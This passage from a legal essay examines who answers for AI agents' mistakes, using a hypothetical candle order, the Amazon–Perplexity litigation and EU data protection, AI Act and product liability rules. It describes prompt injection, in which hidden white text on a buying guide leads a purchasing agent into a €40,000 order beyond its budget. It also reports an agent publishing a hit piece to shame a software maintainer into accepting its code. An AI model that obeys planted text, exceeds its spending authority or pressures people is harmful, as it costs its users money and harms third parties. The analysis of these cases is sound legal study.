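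Another company may well have supplied the software, but Moffatt did not need to know that, and the airline could take up the error with its supplier afterwards. The decision is less helpful when the agent works for the customer and deals with strangers.

### The candle order with five parties

Suppose the gift shop's purchasing agent depends on three companies. One trains the model. A second, the agent provider, rents the model, adds standing instructions such as "prefer suppliers with bulk discounts" and sells the agent to small shops. A third runs a marketplace tool that the agent uses to find wholesalers and place orders.

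While comparing candles, the agent opens an online buying guide whose anonymous author earns commission on sales. The page contains white text on a white background that a human reader would not see. This text says that purchases on sixty-day credit do not count towards a monthly budget, and that purchasing assistants should order at least 10,000 candles. The agent complies and places the €40,000 order.

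This trick is called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts come from its user. People can also tamper with a car's surroundings, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign, but driving systems generally don't follow instructions written on billboards.

The table lists what each party could have foreseen, prevented and observed. Foresight and prevention are familiar from negligence law. Observation matters because a party that cannot see an error has little chance of stopping it or proving later how it happened.

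| Party | Could foresee | Could have prevented | Could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That hidden text would sometimes mislead its model, but nothing about this shop | Some errors of this kind, through better training | The text that passed through its servers |
| Agent provider | That a purchasing agent would meet hostile pages and might overspend | The order, with a cap on everything the shop could owe | The whole run, if it keeps logs |
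| Marketplace tool company | That agents would place some mistaken orders | The order, by holding unusually large ones for confirmation | The order and its credit terms, but not the budget or the buying guide |
| Shop owner | That the agent might overspend | The order, by insisting on approving it, if the agent had that setting | The shop's sales and, eventually, the order confirmation |
| Author of the guide | Exactly this kind of order | The whole incident | Perhaps only the commission |

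Whoever wrote the guide is the most to blame, but the shop cannot find them. Of the others, the agent provider is the best candidate to hold liable. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. They think it favours holding AI providers liable, because users can seldom spot or repair a defect in an agent. In the candle case, the provider could have built a spending cap that includes credit and given it to all its customers.

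Which party had the most influence over an error depends on its cause. Suppose the agent sensibly orders 420 candles, but an update has made the marketplace tool count in cartons of 24, so the shop receives 10,080. In that case, the tool company had the most influence. If the model developer replaces the model overnight and the new version interprets "budget" more loosely, the developer had the most influence, and the agent provider may not have known about the change. If the owner types an extra zero, the owner had the most influence.

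Under Vellinga's principle, responsibility should go to whoever has the most influence over the driving, which for nearly every failure of an automated car is the manufacturer. For the candle order, the responsible party differs from one failure to the next and can be identified only after somebody has found the cause. The principle therefore doesn't help a shop owner who has to decide whom to write to on the day the candles arrive.

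An alternative is to look for the person who wrote the program. An article in Solicitors Journal describes a 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which trading software completed trades at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether a mistake had affected the contracts, the majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the software. This approach works for a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. In the candle example, however, four parties and a stranger each wrote something that shaped the order, and none of the four wrote the decision to place it.

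### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

American judges have disagreed about who is acting when an AI agent shops for a user. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can buy things through a user's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar Californian law.

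In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop entering Amazon users' accounts. She found strong evidence that it had done so "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted the order. It held that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win on this point. The court described Perplexity's Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

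The ruling depended heavily on the route the data took. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The result might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, or if Perplexity had controlled the agent more closely.

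This is a reasonable way to apply a statute about entering computers, but it would be a poor general rule for deciding who answers for an agent. The candle order would be the owner's act if the agent worked through the shop's laptop, but perhaps the provider's if it worked from a data centre, even though the owner typed the same words and the model made the same mistake in both cases.

At a hearing in June, Circuit Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in, according to a court report on Stockopedia. Neither description is clearly wrong. The opinion acknowledges that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

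The judges kept their ruling narrow. EFF, a digital-rights group that had argued in a brief that users do the accessing, points out that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. They also left open whether Perplexity might have to pay compensation for the Assistant's actions under other branches of law. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, but a ruling that users do the accessing may also expose them to legal risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate users through its terms of service.

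Amazon has since turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, that weekend. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords.

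These disputes matter to the candle order because they affect what each party can observe. A marketplace that cannot tell agents from people has no reason to check an agent's strange order more closely, and the agent's provider decides whether the agent identifies itself.

### Agents that hire other agents, and people

Suppose the purchasing agent pays another company's price-research agent, which reads the buying guide and reports that credit orders fall outside the monthly budget. The purchasing agent never opens the guide itself, so its log contains a plausible recommendation from a paid service and no trace of the hidden text. The owner did not choose the research agent and may not know that it exists.

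Gabison and Xian explain that a person in this position usually deals only with the head agent, while the agents below it communicate among themselves, and a mistake by one can mislead the next. Under American law, someone who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking others, the more likely claim is negligent supervision, which is a demanding standard for a shopkeeper who cannot see the other agents.

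It would be fairer for the purchasing agent's provider to answer for every agent that its agent engages, as a builder answers to a customer for the electrician's wiring. Gabison and Xian object that liability for the head agent alone gives nobody a reason to improve the agents below it. That is true if the provider cannot pass the cost down. A builder who keeps paying for bad wiring finds another electrician or demands an indemnity. A provider may not be able to do the same, because its agent may choose a subcontractor in half a second, on standard terms that no human has read. *Governing AI Agents* raises the prior question of whether an agent may delegate to other agents, human or AI. A provider could settle that in software by letting its agent hire only from companies with which the provider has contracts.

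If a court cannot separate the causes, Gabison and Xian expect it to hold each responsible party liable for the full loss, so the shop could sue whichever is easiest to reach. (Data protection law has a related rule for organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data.) Holding each party fully liable helps the shop get compensation, but only at the end of a lawsuit, and it does not establish in advance who must correct the fault.

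Agents can also hire people for physical errands through RentAHuman, a website described in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). One agent advertised for someone to bring its user, David, a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30.

In Krook's main example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and organise its meetings. English criminal law treats a helper who knows nothing of the crime as an "innocent agent", so courts look for the guilty person behind the helper. Here the helpers were directed by software, which cannot have a guilty mind. The user never intended a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. Krook concludes that nobody is liable and calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004.

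The gap exists for crimes that require intent, but it is much smaller for compensation, because negligence requires neither intent nor foresight of the exact events. Krook would fill the gap in criminal law partly with strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risk is common knowledge. That makes more sense for users, who set the goal, than for helpers, who may each know of only one errand.

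### Openly released models and operators nobody can find

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from crabby-rathbun, a GitHub account belonging to an AI agent. According to Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, the agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. The agent replied with a link to a post it had written about Shambaugh. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness.

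In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes "an AI agent of unknown ownership" that tried to shame him into accepting its code. At first nobody claimed responsibility, and the agent remained active on GitHub. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the episode, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent ran with minimal supervision and used models from several companies.

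This case is simpler than the candle order in one respect, because one person apparently set the agent up and left it to run. That person was both deployer and user, and no company was selling the finished agent. A court would probably have little difficulty deciding who should answer for the post, but it would not have that person's name and address. Shambaugh could ask a court to make GitHub disclose its information about the account holder, but that might be only a disposable email address. The model companies could cut off the operator's access, but if the agent's requests went to several of them, none would have seen everything it did.

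Even that leverage disappears when a developer releases a trained model for anyone to download. An operator can run it at home, where no model company sees the requests or can refuse them. The developer can foresee misuse in general terms and train the model to decline some tasks, but people who download it can train those refusals away. After release, the developer cannot recall a private copy or observe what it does.

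A legislator might still hold the developer answerable, because it is the only party that can be found. The developer chose a release it could not reverse, often for commercial reasons, and someone injured by an untraceable agent would otherwise get nothing. But the developer would be paying for conduct it could not monitor or correct. Many companies would probably stop releasing models, which would hurt harmless users, and copies already in circulation would keep running. It seems fairer to require developers to test for foreseeable dangers before release and to hold them liable if they test carelessly, although some victims would go uncompensated.

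The other place to intervene is where the agent acts. GitHub, Amazon or a bank could require an agent to prove who runs it before letting it post, buy or pay. A public register of agents would achieve little unless these companies turned unregistered agents away.

### Agents that act across borders

A car is always in some country, and that country's police can stop it. Article 34bis relies on this by applying only in the territory of the state whose rules the driving system meets. Suppose the gift shop is in Ireland, the agent provider in Singapore, the model developer in California, the tool company in the Netherlands and the wholesaler in Poland. The model may have run on servers in Finland. The candle order did not happen in one country the way a collision does.

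In the European Union, the Rome II Regulation generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, which here is probably Ireland, although lawyers often dispute where a purely financial loss occurs. The shop's contract with the provider may send the dispute to Singapore instead. Even if the shop wins in Ireland, it may need a court in Singapore to enforce the judgment against a company with no money in Europe, which few shopkeepers would attempt for €40,000.

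A state could copy Australia's proposed law on automated vehicles, which requires the answerable company to have a presence in the country. This should work for providers that want to advertise and take payments there. It would not reach a hobbyist abroad whose agent defames a programmer, since the hobbyist sells nothing and has no reason to comply. The Vienna Convention obliges states to tell one another who has registered a foreign car involved in an accident, but most agents have no registration to look up.

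### Agents that outlast their users

Suppose the owner sells the gift shop and forgets about the agent. The agent still has a saved password, a trade account and a schedule, so it keeps ordering candles on the first of every month, even though the shop now sells bicycles. The former owner could have foreseen this but has stopped watching. The new owner sees boxes arrive and does not know why. The provider can see that nobody has opened the agent's log since the spring, and may be the only party that can work out what is happening.

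An abandoned car soon runs out of fuel and someone tows it away, but an abandoned agent keeps running until something it depends on, such as a subscription or a password, stops working. That may take years if the agent has a funded account or runs an openly released model on a forgotten office computer. An agent can also run almost unsupervised when its user has not abandoned it. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on an automatic schedule, with so little supervision that the situation was not very different from having no user.

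An agent's authority could lapse unless its user renews it, perhaps every month if the agent can spend money, just as a dead man's handle stops a train unless the driver keeps hold of it. The deployer would answer for what the agent did before the deadline, and a provider that let it keep running would answer for what it did afterwards. The rule is hardly necessary when an employee sets up an agent and then resigns, because the employer is still the deployer. The rule would do little about agents that people install themselves, because anyone who can edit the software can remove the deadline.

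### Putting one company in front

Road traffic also has many parties. A self-driving taxi's crash may involve the developer, the carmaker, the taxi firm, parts suppliers and remote staff. British legislators made one authorised company answerable to the regulator and had an insurer compensate the victim, leaving them to recover from the others afterwards rather than dividing the blame in advance. A developer at fault still faces the insurer's claim and, if it is the authorised company, penalties, so Gabison and Xian's description of these laws as shielding AI providers from liability is misleading.

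Legislators could make the agent provider answer first in the same way. This would work well for an agent that a company sells as a finished product. The provider in the candle case chose the model, wrote the standing instructions, connected the marketplace tool and kept the log. It could compensate the shop, less a share for any carelessness by the owner, and then claim against the tool company if the tool caused the error. It would recover nothing from the author of the buying guide, just as a taxi firm would be unlikely to recover anything from the vandal with the stickers, but it can spread such losses over thousands of customers.

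Recovery from the other companies is less certain because it depends largely on contracts. According to Solicitors Journal, a Singapore government paper of May 2026 and a July statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, both treat contract as an important starting point. Agreements connect much of the AI supply chain and can allocate losses through indemnities and limits on liability. A large model developer can use such limits to exclude most claims from the small companies that rent its model. The provider in front would then become a liability sink that keeps paying for errors in a model it cannot retrain.

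A provider with three employees may also go bankrupt before it has paid the shop. The British Act guards against this by requiring the authorised company to be financially sound, and car insurance is compulsory. A law for agents would need similar safeguards, and should probably stop model developers from contracting out of liability for defects in their models.

Customers also change the agents they buy. If the owner had connected the marketplace tool, the provider would have had no contract with the company behind it and perhaps wouldn't have known it was in use. Some motorists fit unapproved parts to their cars, but an agent whose tasks have no fixed limits is meant to have new tools connected to it. The provider could still compensate injured outsiders first and then recover the money from the owner, who at least knows which tool was involved. Providers would probably respond by allowing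 only tools they had checked, which would make their agents safer but less useful.

None of this helps when nobody sells the agent. Shambaugh had no provider to pursue because the software was free, and the operator stayed anonymous. Road traffic has a partial answer to that problem too. In Britain, the victim of a hit-and-run driver can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy. The levy raises enough because nearly all lawful drivers must buy insurance, but people who run agents at home pay into no such fund. Money would also have been a poor remedy for Shambaugh while the post stayed online, and only the operator, the agent or the company hosting the post could take it down.

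## Functional definitions in data protection, AI and product law

European Union law already has three definitions that identify the answerable party by its function and aren't limited to one machine or task. Under data protection law, a party answers because it decides why and how to use people's data. Under the AI Act, it answers because it supplies or uses an AI system, and under product liability law, because it still controls a product after selling it. All three laws must work across long chains of suppliers, so they are a fair test of whether a definition can work without the bounded task on which the Vienna Convention relies.

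### The controller sets the purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places most of its duties on the *controller*, which is whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. Personal data means information about an identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything done with it, from reading to deleting. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf. When a dentist stores patient records with a cloud company, the dentist is the controller and the company is the processor.

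European data protection authorities let a processor choose the technical details. They reserve for the controller only decisions about the purpose and the "essential" means, such as whose data to use and how long to keep them.

Dynamic control excludes the choice of destination, whereas the GDPR defines a controller partly by the choice of purpose. Applied to a taxi journey, the GDPR's test would make the passenger who asks for the airport the controller and the driver a processor.

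The controller test therefore applies with little difficulty to software that chooses its own steps. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as one of the means a controller may choose. It determines each outside company's role by starting from the role that company would have if the controller did the same work without an agent. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes this as a distinction between execution and responsibility. The British regulator agrees that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

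### Two rulings on shared control

Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had a page on Facebook. Facebook put cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous visitor statistics. In 2011 a regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that it had no influence over Facebook's data processing and that the authority should have pursued Facebook instead.

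The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed. Its press release on the ruling, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), explains that the company had helped to determine the purposes and means by setting parameters for the statistics, such as its target audience. The company was therefore a joint controller with Facebook, and the authority could act against either. This is a low threshold, since the company had accepted terms it could not negotiate and received only anonymous figures.

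The court qualified this by adding that joint responsibility "does not necessarily imply equal responsibility", in a passage quoted by 5RB, a barristers' chambers. TELFA, an alliance of law firms, noted that a page's owner could admit to being a controller but argue that its influence, and so its liability, was close to nil. The GDPR now restricts that defence against victims. Each controller involved in unlawful processing must pay for the whole damage unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. A controller that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them.

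A second ruling divided responsibility by stage. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019), the shop could be a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, because both companies gained from this. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The law firm Hempsons' *Newsflash* concludes that whether an organisation is a controller depends on the particular operation, not on the relationship between the organisations.

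This is a useful precedent for AI agents, because each of an agent's suppliers also influences only part of its work. A shop that connects an agent to a marketplace tool would be responsible for sending customers' data through the connection, but not for everything the tool's owner later does with that data.

### Customer records and the purchasing agent

The candle order involved hardly any personal data, so the GDPR would not help the gift shop recover its €40,000. But the agent had also read the shop's sales records. Suppose it tried to win a better discount by emailing the wholesaler those records, which included the names, addresses and purchases of 3,000 customers.

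| Party | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | Controller | Chose to have an agent restock the shop using its sales records |
| Agent provider | Processor | Runs the agent for the shop, but would be a controller if it also used the records to improve its product |
| Model developer | Processor, working for the agent provider | Receives the records as text for its model to work on |
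| Marketplace tool company | None for the customers' data | Receives only the shop's order |
| Wholesaler | Separate controller | Decides for itself what to do with the records it receives |

The owner never asked the agent to send the records to anyone, so the first two rows are open to dispute. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides on its own purposes becomes a controller. A customer could argue that the provider did this through its software. But the provider did not choose this use of the records and gained nothing from it, while the shop did want cheaper stock. A court would more likely treat the email as a bad way of pursuing the shop's purpose. The shop would then have to compensate its customers, and could claim against the provider if the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

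That reasoning weakens as the owner's instructions become vaguer. The GDPR requires specific purposes, but the British regulator, the ICO, warns that organisations may set them too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. The AEPD also expects a controller to document where the data go and what role each outside company has, which is nearly impossible if the agent picks its own services as it works. The AEPD therefore recommends lists of approved services, and some control over agents that could give consent on a user's behalf. The GDPR makes the controller define the task, so the legislature did not need to define it.

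Unlike the dynamic control test, the controller test covers a person who sets a goal and does nothing else. It can also place responsibility on the wrong party, such as the shop owner, who can neither inspect nor correct the agent. The AEPD itself lists shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor among the threats that agents bring. The GDPR mostly does not apply to private users because it exempts purely personal or household activities, but this exemption does not cover publishing something to the whole internet. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh would probably have been a controller if based in the EU.

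### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on two kinds of party. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendment left both definitions unchanged.

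Companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties. In the candle order, the model developer is the model provider, the agent provider is the system provider, and the shop is the deployer. These roles do not depend on which decisions the agent made, so nobody has to classify its steps as strategic or tactical.

An article from the legal publisher Conventus Law notes that the EU AI Act never uses the word "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are sufficient, although it calls its views preliminary. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the Act's rules for both apply. One company's compliance does not satisfy another's obligations. AAIF, an industry body for AI agents, warns that a business that adds instructions, memory and tools to someone else's model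 may be the provider of the resulting agent, even if the model's developer has complied.

Official guidance from 2025 deals mostly with models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. An agent provider that writes "prefer suppliers with bulk discounts" into its standing instructions falls far below that threshold. A voluntary code of practice from the same month covers the most capable models. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the code requires developers to test how such a model behaves with tools and inside larger systems, and to assess the risk of losing control of it.

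This helps, but a developer cannot test every agent its customers will build. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only from a particular combination of model, tools and surroundings. The Act relies on the model developer, who knows most about the model, and the shop, which knows most about how it uses the agent, to share what they know.

### How a shop can become a provider

Most of the Act's demanding requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, including education, justice and employment. Under Article 25, another party can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system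 so that it becomes high-risk.

Sifting job applications is a high-risk use, unlike buying candles. If the shop owner uses the purchasing agent to rank forty applicants for a Christmas job, the owner has changed the agent's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system. A small shop could hardly carry out the duties of such a provider.

As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help such a newcomer by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

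The result changes if the company sold the agent as a general assistant. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses consistently in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, the assistant's provider would have had the high-risk duties from the start.

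This should discourage companies from describing a product as general to avoid the rules for specialised agents, because the broader description brings heavier duties. But the Act still defines "intended purpose" by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This gives providers a power similar to the one carmakers have when they decide whether to tell customers to keep watching the road.

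New tools are a harder case than new purposes. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed. An agent that users can connect to any tool may undergo such a change every week or never, depending on how broadly the provider first described it. The Commission planned to develop guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

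The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm COBALT, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

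### The candle order under the AI Act

The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission's final guidelines list AI agents among the examples. According to Conventus Law, the May draft of those guidelines went further than the Act's wording. If a provider could not reliably tell whether its agent would interact with a person, the agent had to identify itself wherever such interaction was reasonably foreseeable.

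An agent that emails the wholesaler's sales department would therefore have to disclose that it is an AI. A clerk who knows this might check an order for 10,000 candles before accepting it. But because the duty protects only people, it would not oblige an agent to identify itself to a marketplace's servers, which is what Amazon wanted from Perplexity.

The Act gives the shop little other help. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real experiment, similar to the candle order, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An agent sold only to run vending machines would probably not be high-risk, so the Act's accuracy and robustness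 requirements would not apply to it.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy is the right measure for tasks with no single correct answer. They think robustness comes closer but is difficult to achieve in practice.

The Act's roles cover more of the companies involved than dynamic control does. They include a model developer that performs no part of the task in real time, a deployer that merely puts the agent to work, and a party that changes what a system is for. But the Act does not attribute the agent's conduct to anyone or compensate victims. A court can identify the provider and still have no rule under the Act for deciding who pays for the candles. Many private users are not deployers, and most openly licensed systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions or have transparency duties.

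### Manufacturer's control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, does require manufacturers to pay compensation for certain kinds of damage caused by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The recitals also cover software that customers use over the internet, so liability does not depend on whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

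The most useful idea for AI agents is *manufacturer's control*, which can arise in two ways:

- The manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so.
- The manufacturer is able to supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through someone else.

Manufacturers have long had the defence that a defect probably did not exist when they first put the product on the market. The directive keeps this defence but removes it for several kinds of defect within the manufacturer's control, including those caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company whose update makes an agent defective therefore cannot defend itself by proving that the agent worked well when it was first put on the market.

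Manufacturer's control therefore covers the overnight retraining, which dynamic control does not. It gives legal form to Smith's suggestion that companies act through systems they continue to supervise and update, but it does not call the company a driver.

Suppose the shop owner also uses the agent at home and asks it to remove duplicate files from a family computer. The model developer replaced the model the night before. The new version applies "duplicate" too loosely and deletes the only copies of ten years of photographs.

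The agent provider is the manufacturer and is liable for the model as a component it built into its product. The model developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the owner can claim the full amount from either. Neither company can exclude this liability to the owner by contract. The agent provider may have waived its right to recover from the model developer, but the directive expressly protects such a waiver only if the supplier of the software component is a small company. National law determines whether a waiver in favour of a large developer is valid.

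The directive also makes it easier for the owner to prove the case. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains why proof is difficult. AI systems are opaque and unpredictable, some keep changing as they learn, and many parties contribute to them, so even an expert with the training data and logs may not be able to show what caused the harm. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, or if the owner shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

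If hidden text on a web page had told the agent to delete the photographs, the attacker's role would not reduce what the provider owes. The provider could not rely on the defence for defects that science could not yet discover, because engineers know about prompt injection even though they cannot fully prevent it. It could still argue that the agent was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts have yet to decide how much resistance to such attacks people are entitled to expect from an agent.

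The provider's liability is also uncertain if the owner added the tool that caused the damage. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. A tool that the owner found and installed may therefore be outside the provider's control. A court would still consider that the provider could foresee people using such tools with its agent.

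### What product liability leaves out

The shop could not claim compensation for the candles under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Even if the shop owner trades as an individual, an unwanted debt of €40,000 fits none of these categories. Interface was probably right to expect European product liability law to apply to AI agents, but many of the mistakes agents make at work cause only financial loss.

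Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. This protects volunteers, but it can leave someone injured by an agent run at home with no manufacturer to claim against.

The directive is only partly successful with foreign suppliers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, liability passes to a company that handles delivery, but the directive defines such companies by warehousing, packaging and dispatching goods. If a Singapore company sells an agent only online, there may be no delivery company to claim against.

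The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but the 1985 law covers only products placed on the market before that day, so neither law covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

It is less clear which law governs an agent that a company first sold in 2025 and has changed every month since. The directive dates a product from when it first became available. The company could argue that the agent is still the 2025 product, and a customer could reply that a new model has made it a different product. The customer's argument has some support in the directive, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims after a substantial modification.

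### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 for fault-based claims, might have helped with losses that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the AI system did. It would have applied to any harm that national law already compensated, so it did not exclude businesses or purely financial losses. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

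The shop owner probably lost little by this. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and in the candle case it is easy to prove. It is harder to prove that the provider was at fault for not building a spending cap that included credit, and the proposal would have left that to the owner. The presumption would have mattered more if a careless change to the model and a careless change to the tool had both come shortly before the order, and nobody could tell which had caused it.

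The shop is left with its contract and national negligence rules, which differ by country and often restrict claims for purely financial loss.

### A limited kind of harm instead of a limited task

None of these three laws needs a closed list of functions like the one for driving, because each is limited in another way. The GDPR covers only personal data, the AI Act applies most of its duties only to listed uses, and the Product Liability Directive compensates only certain kinds of damage. The Vienna Convention's definition instead limits the task, which leaves national legislatures free to attach any kind of liability to it. A law with neither kind of limit would make some company answer for everything any agent did, and no company could estimate the cost in advance.

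A legislature that wants to cover the candle order could therefore define the harm without specifying the task. For example, the law could cover any commitment an agent makes beyond a spending limit set by its user, and state that the limit includes credit. This would still not cover an agent that spends the permitted €4,000 on something useless.

The best test for who should answer for such a commitment is probably who can supply updates to the agent. This is easier to prove than who made which decision, and a party that can update the agent can correct the fault in every other copy. Often two parties meet the test, because the model developer and the agent provider can each change part of the agent. In that case, the Product Liability Directive lets the injured person claim in full from either. When somebody runs an agent at home on free software, the operator meets the test because they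 can change the software at any time, but they may be impossible to find.

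## Agency law, registration, insurance and legal personality

A self-driving car has a number plate, a registered keeper and an insurance policy, and a court can use traffic law to decide whether it drove wrongly. The gift shop's purchasing agent had none of these. The oldest proposal for filling the gap is to apply agency law, which needs no new institution because courts have long decided who pays when something goes wrong while one person is acting for another.

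### Agency law and vicarious liability

In agency law, an *agent* is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. If the gift shop sends a human buyer to a trade fair with authority to spend €4,000, the buyer's orders up to that sum bind the shop. A related rule, *vicarious liability*, makes employers liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even if the employers were careful.

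Under either rule, a court asks whether the act was part of the assigned task, so no list of functions is needed, and judges are used to vague tasks. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without naming a platform, a product or a type of customer. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a human given that instruction would have to interpret it reasonably, infer what the principal wants and sometimes ask. By that standard, a small shop's budget of €4,000 plainly limits purchases on credit too, so the candle order exceeded the agent's authority.

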